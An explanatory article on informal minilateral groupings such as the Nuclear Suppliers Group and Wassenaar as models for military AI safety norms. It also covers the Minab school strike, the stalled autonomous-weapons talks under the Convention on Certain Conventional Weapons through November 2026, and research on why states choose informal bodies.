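# Informal minilateral groupings and military AI safety norms

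## What are informal minilateral groupings and military AI safety norms?

An informal minilateral grouping is a small, selected set of states that meets regularly to coordinate policy without a founding treaty and with little or no staff. One example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for exporting nuclear material and equipment. The Wassenaar Arrangement plays a similar role for conventional arms and for civilian goods with military uses. A military AI safety norm is a shared expectation about how armed forces should build, test and use artificial intelligence to avoid unintended harm. Governments have begun to write such norms down, mostly outside treaties, and the small export-control groups are one possible model for future agreements on military AI.

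### What makes an organization informal

Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, define an informal intergovernmental organization by three features. It has at least three member states, represented at meetings by people senior enough to commit their governments politically. The members have told each other explicitly what they expect, for example in a communiqué or memorandum, but have signed no treaty. They hold recurring meetings but have no secretariat or headquarters. A formal organization, such as NATO or the International Atomic Energy Agency, has both a treaty and permanent staff.

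Because these groups have no secretariat, they avoid the risk that permanent staff will develop aims of their own, but members must organize the meetings themselves. The G20 rotates its chair, and Australia and France host the annual plenary of the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

Vabulas and Snidal counted 149 informal intergovernmental organizations, starting with the Concert of Europe in 1815. About 32% of them deal with security, against 4% of formal organizations, largely because governments guard their freedom of action most closely on security. The count is rough. Informal groups leave few records, so the list probably favours those with websites and rich members, and the researchers excluded 235 "close calls".

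So many close calls are to be expected if formality comes in degrees. In an earlier draft, *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, Vabulas and Snidal (2011) set out the whole range. At the loosest end there is no organization at all. Next come tacit understandings, where states behave alike without having discussed it, and then one-off explicit agreements such as the 1985 Plaza communiqué on exchange rates. These are followed by talks that aim at a treaty, and then by conference series, such as the climate conferences, which governments attend as guests and not as members. Informal organizations like the G20 sit near the middle. After them come treaties with no full organization attached, working groups inside formal organizations, formal organizations such as the World Trade Organization, and finally the European Union, which can make rules and enforce them on its members.

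The order is only approximate, because a body can be formal in one respect and loose in another. A body's formality can also change over time. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade set the rules for world trade for 47 years, with a borrowed secretariat, before the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. But some groups stay informal permanently, and pushing them to formalize can do damage. Vabulas and Snidal do not treat informality as just a stage before formalization.

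### Size is a separate question

This definition does not limit the number of members. The 29 informal organizations on the 2011 list ranged in size from four states (the BRIC countries) to 131 (the Group of 77, a caucus of developing countries). Treaties can also have few parties, such as the 1951 ANZUS security treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

Informal organizations are on average smaller than formal ones, which is probably why people confuse informality with small size. This confusion makes results harder to explain. If a small informal group agrees on something in a year, the reason might be that it has few members or that the agreement did not need ratification, and one example cannot show which.

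A grouping is called minilateral more because its membership is selective than because it is small. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has just under fifty member governments, but a new government can join only if the existing members agree.

| | Selected membership | Open to all or nearly all |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | ANZUS | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons |
| No treaty | Nuclear Suppliers Group; Wassenaar Arrangement | REAIM summits |

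The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Any state may join, and more than 120 have. Its meetings in Geneva are the main treaty forum for talks on autonomous weapons. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023, produce texts that governments may endorse but that are not legally binding. Fifty-eight states endorsed the first text and 63 endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, according to *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, an expert commission that the Dutch foreign ministry set up.

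The grid leaves out how a body makes decisions. The Convention, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement all work by consensus, which gives every member a veto. The Convention is a large treaty forum, while the other two are selective and informal, so a stall in any of them can't automatically be attributed to its size or legal form.

Several cases are hard to classify. Wassenaar has a small secretariat in Vienna, so on a strict reading of the 2020 definition it is a hybrid. It still belongs in the informal row because it has no founding treaty and its staff serve the members without independent authority over them. The REAIM summits resemble a conference series more than an organization, since governments attend and choose whether to endorse the outcome documents but never become members. The commission would like a yearly REAIM meeting to grow into a permanent dialogue.

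The Proliferation Security Initiative is the hardest to classify. The United States launched it in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. It has no legal status, secretariat or headquarters, and each government decides case by case whether to take part in an exercise. About twenty states do the regular planning, but more than a hundred have endorsed its principles, so its size depends on which group one counts.

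### What military AI covers

Armed forces use AI for tasks ranging from screening recruits' medical records to steering drones. GC REAIM sorted these uses by how far they differ from civilian ones, how much harm a failure would do, how heavily they depend on machine learning, and how easily a fault would spread to other systems. On this basis, it prioritized command and control, intelligence, weapons and cyber operations. In these areas, arguments about safety mostly concern three kinds of system.

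Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. More than forty states have deployed close-in weapon systems since the 1980s, mostly guns on warships that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. Other autonomous weapons range more widely, such as Israel's Harpy, a munition that loiters over an area until it finds a radar to destroy, and Russia's V2U drone, which can attack after losing contact with its operator.

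A decision-support system may describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend an action, but a person decides whether to use force. The best-known is the Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, and Palantir became the main contractor after Google withdrew in 2018 following employee protests. In the 2026 war on Iran, Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also matched targets with the units best placed to hit them and generated plans of attack, including the choice of munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Because a human gives the order, a rule written only for autonomous weapons would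 not cover these systems.

The remaining kind is AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the network that detects an attack and carries a leader's orders. AI could process warning data faster and give leaders more time to think. If it connects to wider networks, it could also give an enemy a new system to deceive. A government that fears losing its arsenal to a very fast strike also has a reason to fire first.

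### The risks a safety norm would address

The most obvious risk is malfunction. A machine-learning system can fail on inputs unlike its training data, and such inputs are constant in war, partly because the enemy deliberately creates them. The system's inner workings are often too opaque for anyone to find the cause afterwards.

Misidentifying targets can kill the wrong people. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are old for this field and should not be taken to describe the current software, but they show that a military can field a system while it still performs worse than the people it assists.

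Over-reliance is a human error in which operators stop checking output that arrives quickly and is usually right. Speed makes this worse because Maven can cut strike planning from hours or days to minutes, leaving people less time to notice mistakes.

If opponents both hand part of their warning and response to software, each has less time to work out what the other intends and may escalate after mistaking an error for an attack. GC REAIM also thinks AI could calm a crisis by improving each side's knowledge of the other. The concern about escalation rests mostly on reasoning about incentives, while for misidentification and over-reliance there is now a case to study.

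### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. Counts of the dead differ, with *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) giving at least 175 in March and later headlines giving 123 children. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

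Early accounts suggested that software was not to blame for the strike on the Iranian school. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, had labelled the school as a target and passed that on to US Central Command, which ran the operation. Anonymous officials thought AI was an "unlikely" cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated targeting data blamed for strike on Iranian school*, which relays The New York Times. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt that this was a military site.

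In September, American media reported the findings of Pentagon investigators on the strike that hit an Iranian primary school, and the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 carried the details in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). The school's site had been a military facility years earlier, but commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff then relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

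A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports the company's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Dataconomy reported that Palantir executive Louis Mosley had earlier told the BBC that the military remains accountable for how it uses Maven.

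Palantir's answer and the investigators' reported finding are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest, and they come close to describing the same fact. The false label came from a human intelligence process, so the software may well have worked as designed. But people can over-rely on a working system if they trust it to do a check that nobody built it to do. This is all provisional, because the evidence reached the public through anonymous officials. DeCamp (2026), relaying Bloomberg in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, reported that senior Pentagon officials meant to hold back the investigators' report until after the November midterm elections. The officials had not released it by late November.

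A norm requiring human approval of every strike would probably not have saved the school, since humans were involved throughout, but a norm requiring someone to check the age of a target record before acting on it might have.

### When a norm exists

GC REAIM defines norms broadly, as shared understandings of appropriate behaviour, whether legal or social. This definition is fair but hard to test, because governments often announce shared understandings. A stricter test has four criteria.

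For an expectation to count as a norm, someone must have stated it precisely enough that a breach would be recognizable. "Check the date of the target data" meets this condition, but "use AI responsibly" is too vague. The states whose conduct matters must have accepted it, which for military AI means the states that have the systems, not only their worried neighbours. They must also follow it, and their compliance is most telling when it puts them at a disadvantage. When a state breaks the norm, others must cite it in their complaints, and the offender must deny the facts or claim an exception instead of ignoring the complaint.

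Invoking a norm lets it survive violations, which do more harm when met with silence. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in Nicaragua v. United States (1986), holding that a state that breaks a rule but defends itself by appealing to the rule's own exceptions confirms the rule more than it weakens it.

An endorsement count, such as the 63 states at Seoul, is evidence only that those states accept the norms. Minab shows how much invoking a norm depends on information. Other governments can hardly accuse a military of skipping a particular check while the report on which checks it skipped remains unpublished.

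Norms can also develop without anyone stating them. The commission warns that how militaries routinely design, buy and use AI shapes what everyone later regards as normal. If commanders get used to approving machine-generated target lists within minutes, that may become the shared expectation, and any later written rule will have to change it.

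## Why have larger formal forums not agreed rules for military AI?

Governments have tried to write such rules in two forums with broad membership. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The UN General Assembly in New York has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023 and on military AI more broadly since 2024. By December 2026 neither forum had produced a binding rule, which is largely why small informal groups look attractive.

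### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons grows by adding protocols, each on one kind of weapon. It has five, including a ban on blinding lasers that the parties adopted in 1995. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

The talks began with informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties created a Group of Governmental Experts at the end of 2016, which has met every year since 2017, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group is open to every party. In 2019 it agreed eleven guiding principles. Under one of them, humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can hold a machine accountable.

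The group can act only within its mandate, which the parties set by consensus. In 2021 they told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked instead for elements of an instrument, meaning a text that may or may not be a treaty, "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, called this a "carefully crafted formula". The wording let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one work on the same draft.

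Most treaty proposals have two tiers. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that no commander could use lawfully, for example because nobody can predict whom they will attack. They would allow the rest under restrictions, such as limits on target type, area and duration, with a person able to step in. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would probably be legal under such a treaty. Much of the argument is about how much the prohibition would add to existing law. The laws of war already forbid attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a government can accept the ban in principle and still maintain that no new law is needed. Campaigners want a wider ban that covers any autonomous weapon aimed at people.

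The draft became known as the rolling text. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced it in 2024 and kept revising it as governments commented. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes a provisionally agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons close to the usual definition. Some of the wording was still in square brackets, which mark disputed phrases. The group also worked on the basis that nothing was agreed until everything was.

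That last condition gave a lot of power to whoever was least satisfied at the end. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), Belgium had warned earlier in 2026 against a "consensus spree" of deletions. As the group's final session closed in September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats were unsure the group would reach any agreement. The group did adopt a report by consensus on 4 September, but it was shorter than the draft.

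The remaining text is still substantial. In den Bosch presented the report a week later at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference, which the parties hold about every five years to take stock of the Convention. According to an unofficial, machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report includes a description of the weapons, a requirement of human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. The Austrian delegate welcomed it but complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been cut. Campaigners made the same complaint, but it carries more weight from a government that had just accepted the result.

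Russia's delegate told the same meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control. The delegate also called the Convention, where Russia has a veto, the best possible platform and said that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive.

### The November 2026 conference

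The Seventh Review Conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November and ended early on the 21st. The most ambitious proposal came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Under it, the experts would negotiate for 25 days across three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had also called for a binding treaty, and the ICRC (2026) had urged governments to launch the negotiations at this conference.

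Support had grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. In August 2026 the coalition's paper *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) called on governments to use the November conference to mandate negotiations on a legal instrument. Halfway through that conference the coalition counted 98 supporters, according to the legal news service Jurist. Part of the increase comes from a looser test, since the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating. A Reuters report, published by Chronicle.lu as *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), also put the number of countries in favour of binding rules at around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

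The opponents wanted different things. The United States proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Russia objected to both the substance and the procedure. It opposed the agenda on the opening day, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) traced the disruption to a dispute over the rights of observers, who include campaign groups.

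*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Much of the bargaining took place in private, and the text changed as follows.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
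| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account is hallway talk, such as the story that Russia's delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. But news agencies confirm the main events. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Reuters reported that diplomats spent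 hours on a handful of words and that some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

The accounts divide the blame differently between Russia and the United States. Løvold's headline names both, but the story itself describes only Russia holding out at the end. Reuters also attributed the weakening to Russia. Most likely, the United States opposed a binding mandate and had argued for something much looser, while Russia did the blocking in the last hours. Nobody outside the room can tell whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 text if Russia had.

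Accounts also differ on whether the conference failed. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying The Guardian, described a collapse. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), wrote that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground", but also quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who saw a "significant achievement". Thöni pointed out that the parties had reached a result despite a deeply divided world. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

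The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. It will then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist, and adopting either will again require consensus. Most treaty supporters had asked for this date, but they lost the promise that the result would be legally binding.

The change of verb probably matters less than the overnight struggle suggests. In 2019, on Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty. But its mandate named a convention as the goal, whereas the Geneva mandate leaves the goal open. The Geneva group has still made real, if very slow, progress, with its mandate moving from "possible measures" in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and now to an instrument.

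### The General Assembly

Even a strong sixth protocol would leave out most military AI, including decision-support software like Maven. The General Assembly has taken up both autonomous weapons and military AI more broadly. It decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on these subjects are only recommendations.

In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, calling on the parties to the Convention to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". The same month it adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and a separate one on AI in nuclear command. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, had brought the military AI question to the Assembly a year earlier.

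After Donald Trump returned to office, the United States voted against the resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI, having supported their predecessors in 2024. The new administration objected to international governance of AI in general. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. American policy on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons changed much less. The Biden administration had also preferred voluntary commitments, but it was willing to vote for UN discussions.

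Talks on military AI more broadly are at about the stage that talks on autonomous weapons had reached in 2014, when the expert meetings began. In 2025 Guterres published a report gathering governments' views on the opportunities and risks, focusing on uses other than autonomous weapons. The 2025 resolution led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, where governments could compare positions but had no mandate to negotiate. The exchanges produced no rules.

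### What the slow forums have achieved

Defenders of these forums point first to their membership. The Convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Few other bodies bring those states together with the ones most worried about having military AI used against them. This mix was a large part of why the British delegate called the Convention "uniquely suited" to the subject in September. States can also learn something about one another from a text they all accept.

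The parties have also settled vocabulary. In 2014 delegates disagreed about whether autonomous weapons existed, and some talks stalled over whether the term covered missile defences that navies had used for decades. The parties now have a working description of the weapon and an agreed statement that using it requires human judgment and control. Negotiators of any later agreement, including one among a few states, can use those terms instead of arguing about them again.

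Slow talks may also shape practice. In den Bosch argued that the value of the work went well beyond the report, because detailed exchanges had moved delegations from political positioning to legal, military and technical questions. That is plausible, since a defence ministry that has to explain each year how its commanders control a weapon needs to have an answer. But In den Bosch chaired the talks, and nobody has shown that a military designed or used a weapon differently because of them. The weapons have spread in Ukraine while the talks continued.

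### The consensus rule or the disagreement behind it

The November conference would probably have launched negotiations on a protocol if it had decided by majority vote. Around 100 countries were in favour, and they gave up one phrase after another only because a single state could block the whole text.

The rule also gives a determined government easy ways to use up time. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure at the November 2024 annual meeting only if the parties restricted observers, so the parties had to meet informally. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reported that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. The experts had 30 days of formal meetings over the three years of the last mandate, and the seven states' plan would have fitted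 nearly as many into one year. None of this time was lost because of disagreement about what an autonomous weapon should be allowed to do.

But the parties banned blinding lasers under the same rule in 1995, when few armed forces had any and the United States was giving up its own programmes. Bot Mutiny repeats The Guardian's claim that the Convention has produced no new law on weapons for 30 years. That overlooks a 2003 protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions, but the parties have banned no weapon since the 1990s. Consensus seems to work when the major militaries have little to lose. But autonomous weapons are already in use, and Russia's delegate spoke in September of their "big advantages".

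The treaty's supporters could also negotiate outside the Convention, which some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should consider. Like-minded governments did this in 1997 for anti-personnel mines and in 2008 for cluster munitions, after the Convention's parties could not agree to ban them. The General Assembly could start such a process by vote. Instead, the 164 states returned the question to the Convention's talks in Geneva, probably because many of them doubt the value of a treaty without the states that build the weapons.

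Those two treaties support the doubt, at least in part, because the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Campaigners reply that a ban also changes the behaviour of states that have not joined it, and the United States has barely used anti-personnel mines since 1997, although it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024.

The consensus rule explains why there is no mandate to negotiate, and it accounts for several wasted meetings. But disagreement is the larger reason there are no rules that the main military powers would follow. Not all of these powers oppose new rules. China told the September meeting that it supports developing rules within the Convention, and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. The open refusals of binding law came mainly from the United States, Russia and Israel, which would still have refused under a different voting rule.

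## What do states gain and lose by keeping a group small and informal?

When a large forum stalls, governments often move the subject to a smaller, less formal one. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) recount how powerful Western states grew tired of losing votes to developing countries and of international bureaucracies, which they found rigid and expensive. In the United States, both parties came to prefer the alternatives, including the Proliferation Security Initiative. Researchers agree that states now create informal bodies far more often than they did fifty years ago, but disagree about whether governments choose these bodies because they suit the problem or because they suit the negotiators.

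### Six reasons to stay informal

Vabulas and Snidal argue that states weigh the benefits of acting together against the autonomy they give up and the effort it takes. Six considerations can lead them to choose an informal organization: flexibility, sovereignty, control of information, speed, a light bureaucracy and crisis management. Each advantage has a drawback, usually because the same feature produces both.

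Treaty negotiators have to anticipate what might go wrong, because changing the text later usually means another round of ratification. An informal group can revise its commitments as it goes. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, who follow a common policy on exporting missile technology, can change their list of controlled items by agreeing among themselves. This flexibility is attractive for military AI, where a definition can go out of date within a couple of years. However, a member can abandon a commitment about as easily as the group can revise it, so the others have less reason to rely on it.

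The Shanghai Five is one example of how informal groups can accommodate states' concerns about sovereignty. China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan began holding summits in 1996 while they still had border disputes, and the informal setting helped them settle disputes and agree on confidence-building measures. However, their 1996 agreement on military confidence-building was a treaty, and in 2001 they founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which later acquired a charter and a secretariat. An informal group can evidently be a good place to negotiate binding promises. When promises are not binding, a member that breaks them damages its reputation but may face few other consequences.

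Informal groups can keep discussions private more easily because they produce few records. Formal organizations have come under pressure to publish their records, whereas informal groups rarely record votes. Nuclear suppliers can publish the list of goods they control and still discuss in private which buyers worry them. Militaries might also be more willing to describe an AI failure in such a setting. These discussions do not always stay secret. In August 2011, G20 governments held an unannounced call about falling markets, with no published agenda or minutes, but the South Korean government then disclosed it. When discussions do stay secret, parliaments and excluded states cannot check what the members promised.

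An informal agreement can take effect quickly because no legislature has to approve it. The Cartagena Group, 27 countries that want an ambitious climate agreement, could talk about cutting their own emissions without first winning support for the cuts at home. But without that support, a new government may see no reason to keep the commitment.

Keeping a group's bureaucracy small spares members a staff with its own aims, but leaves them without most of the services a staff provides. In Vabulas and Snidal's analysis, a formal organization can support meetings, run operations, produce joint work, pool resources and develop norms. Members of an informal body can do the last three among themselves, but they have no neutral party to check who is complying.

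In a crisis, leaders in a small, informal group can talk immediately and leave formal procedures for later. In the 2008 financial crisis, members of the G8 and G20 used those groups to agree on a common position and set the agenda for larger bodies. This flexibility favours the most powerful governments, which belong to more groups and can take a problem to whichever one is most likely to produce the answer they want.

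Most of these advantages come from informality and would survive in a large group. The Group of 77 can be flexible despite its size, though it could hardly keep its discussions secret. Small size mainly adds secrecy and speed, and it disadvantages the states left out. The G8 supplemented the International Monetary Fund for its own members, who could agree on a position before a meeting. It came closer to replacing the Fund for other members, because the G8 had already made the decision. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had a similar problem early on. Its narrow membership was part of the reason governments set up a wider forum, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, in the late 1970s.

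When Vabulas and Snidal published this theory in 2013, they supported it with a paired case comparison. This method examines whether the difference in outcome between two cases, here their level of formality, follows from the differences the theory identifies. It can show that the mechanisms are plausible but not how often they operate, because researchers choose the pair knowing the theory. Vabulas and Snidal offered their pair as an illustration of their claims. Finding out whether the pattern is general requires counting cases.

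### How many there are

Two counts show that the number of informal intergovernmental organizations has grown. *The Supply of Informal International Governance* (Manulak and Snidal) reports an increase from 27 to more than 140 since 1990, while formal organizations rose only from 320 to 340. *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016) reports 31 informal bodies in 1975 and 179 in 2005, when they made up about a third of all active intergovernmental organizations.

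The totals differ because they use different definitions. The 149 bodies in Vabulas and Snidal's second dataset had to begin without a secretariat, and the total includes those that later ceased to exist or became formal. Roger requires only a non-binding founding document, so a body with a small secretariat can qualify. The Wassenaar Arrangement clearly qualifies under Roger's definition but is a hybrid under Vabulas and Snidal's.

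Whether informal groups look small also depends on how they are defined. Vabulas and Snidal found an average of 24 members, against 37 for formal organizations. Roger and Rowan (2023), in *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, found the two kinds similar in size. Even in Vabulas and Snidal's data the gap is modest, with 81% of informal bodies having forty or fewer members compared with 72% of formal ones. A government that wants a small group therefore has to restrict its membership deliberately, since going without a treaty does not by itself keep a group small.

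### How long they last

By 2017, only 19 of the 149 informal bodies had died without a replacement, although such bodies look easy to abandon. Another 36 had become more formal, and 94 continued as before, at an average age of 19 years. Vabulas and Snidal compare this 13% death rate with Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that 178 of 528 formal organizations founded between 1815 and 2015, or 34%, had died.

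Researchers think many formal organizations survive after governments lose interest because secretariat staff have an interest in defending them. Informal groups have no such staff, so it is surprising that they last. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that they do because members learn to value them and can easily repurpose them. The G7 began with a summit in 1975 that leaders meant to hold only once. France, Germany and Poland started the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to help with reconciliation and later used it to support Poland's entry into the European Union.

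The comparison probably makes informal groups look more durable than they are, as Vabulas and Snidal partly concede. Most informal groups are young and have had less time to die. Many formal organizations had to survive a world war, and almost no informal group has faced one. Groups that failed quickly may also be missing from the list. A body counts as dead only after ten years without activity, and shortening this to five years raises the death rate to 18%. Survival can also mean little. Relations within the Weimar Triangle cooled after Poland's 2015 election, and a dataset of this kind cannot distinguish a group in that condition from one doing useful work.

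Informal groups also take little effort to maintain. A government that has lost interest in one can send a junior official, or nobody, instead of going to the trouble of closing it. The survival figures therefore offer some reassurance that a military AI group would still exist in twenty years, but very little reassurance that its members would still be following its rules.

Verdier, who studied security cooperation over two centuries, argues that informal cooperation lasts only where a state has other possible partners. Without a treaty, a state's one good protection against a partner that cheats is to leave and find another. With that option, informal cooperation can survive a mild prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating although both would be better off if neither did. Verdier assumes that great powers have this option when the world is not divided into opposing blocs.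 If so, an informal understanding between the United States and China is one of the hardest to sustain, because neither can find a substitute for the other.

### Why some members later delegate more

Of the 36 informal bodies that became more formal, 21 added a permanent secretariat, 4 adopted a treaty and 11 did both. Those 11 took more than twenty years on average to make the change. Only about one informal body in ten ever acquired a treaty. Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organization that became informal.

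*Informal organizations over time* (2024) examines why members increase delegation, even though states like informal designs partly because they limit how much authority anyone can hand over. *Discovering Cooperation* offers a possible explanation from work on international organizations in general. Some founding agreements are open-ended, so members can take up new problems as they arise. Members then delegate the work that new policies create. An informal group with a vague purpose seems especially open to this.

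A group on military AI could plausibly follow the same path. Members who began by comparing test methods might want a shared record of accidents, which someone would have to maintain. Hiring a small staff to do so would be useful, but it would not count as hardening, because each member's legal duties would stay the same.

### The rival explanation

Roger doubts that states usually match the form of an organization to the problem. Groups that deal with the same subject, such as money laundering or banking, in different regions often differ in how formal they are, which is hard to explain if the problem determines the form. Roger looks instead at who negotiates and the domestic conditions they face.

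Independent agencies, such as financial regulators, tend to want informal bodies because a treaty would bring legislators and diplomats into their affairs. Elected politicians and their ministries tend to prefer treaties, which carry prestige and are harder for their successors to undo. But if too many people at home could block ratification, politicians settle for something informal. When governments disagree about the form, the more powerful ones tend to get their way. The history of world trade rules shows several of these patterns. Opposition in the United States blocked the planned International Trade Organization in the late 1940s. American officials built up the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade as an alternative, and European governments that may have preferred a more formal body went along.

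To test this, Roger studied 90 organizations that 25 rich democracies had created between 1950 and 2005. Roger scored each member of a founding delegation +1 if they came from an independent agency and −1 if they came from a political institution such as a foreign ministry, then averaged the scores within each delegation and weighted the countries by the size of their economies. A second measure captured how many actors in each country could block a policy. Other measures represented the reasons given by theorists such as Vabulas and Snidal, including urgency, uncertainty and the need for secrecy.

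The probability that a body would be informal rose with both of Roger's own factors, by about 20 percentage points for a typical increase (one standard deviation) in agency involvement and by about 13 points for a typical increase in domestic obstacles. Uncertainty and urgency had no clear effect. A greater need for secrecy went with more formal organizations, the opposite of what Vabulas and Snidal would expect. As one of the older ideas predicted, an informal body was about 15 points less likely where members had more scope to cheat.

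These results are a serious problem for the claim that states choose informality mainly because it is fast and flexible. However, the secrecy measure is crude, since Roger treated every organization dealing with security or money as needing secrecy. The result also fits poorly with the large share of security bodies in Vabulas and Snidal's dataset. Part of the disagreement must come from the samples, because Roger's includes only bodies founded solely by rich democracies. That leaves out the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the Soviet Union helped found, and Wassenaar, which Russia helped found.

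There is less evidence about power than about domestic politics. Weighting countries by the size of their economies assumes that large ones get their way, so it cannot show that they do. Roger found no clear effect from the United States, France or Britain taking part. Weaker states also use informal groups, and the Group of 77 has held up votes at a UN trade body until its members got what they wanted. *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) describes established powers using such groups to keep their privileges and rising powers using them to demand more. Neither side has to agree to permanent terms while the balance between them is changing, which could appeal to governments that do not yet know who will lead in military AI.

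Roger's theory only partly explains informal initiatives on military AI. Defence and foreign ministries do most of the negotiating, and Roger classes them as political institutions that would normally prefer a treaty. Under his theory, then, domestic obstacles must explain why they choose informal initiatives. This explanation fits the United States well, because a treaty there needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and a president can rarely count on that for arms control.

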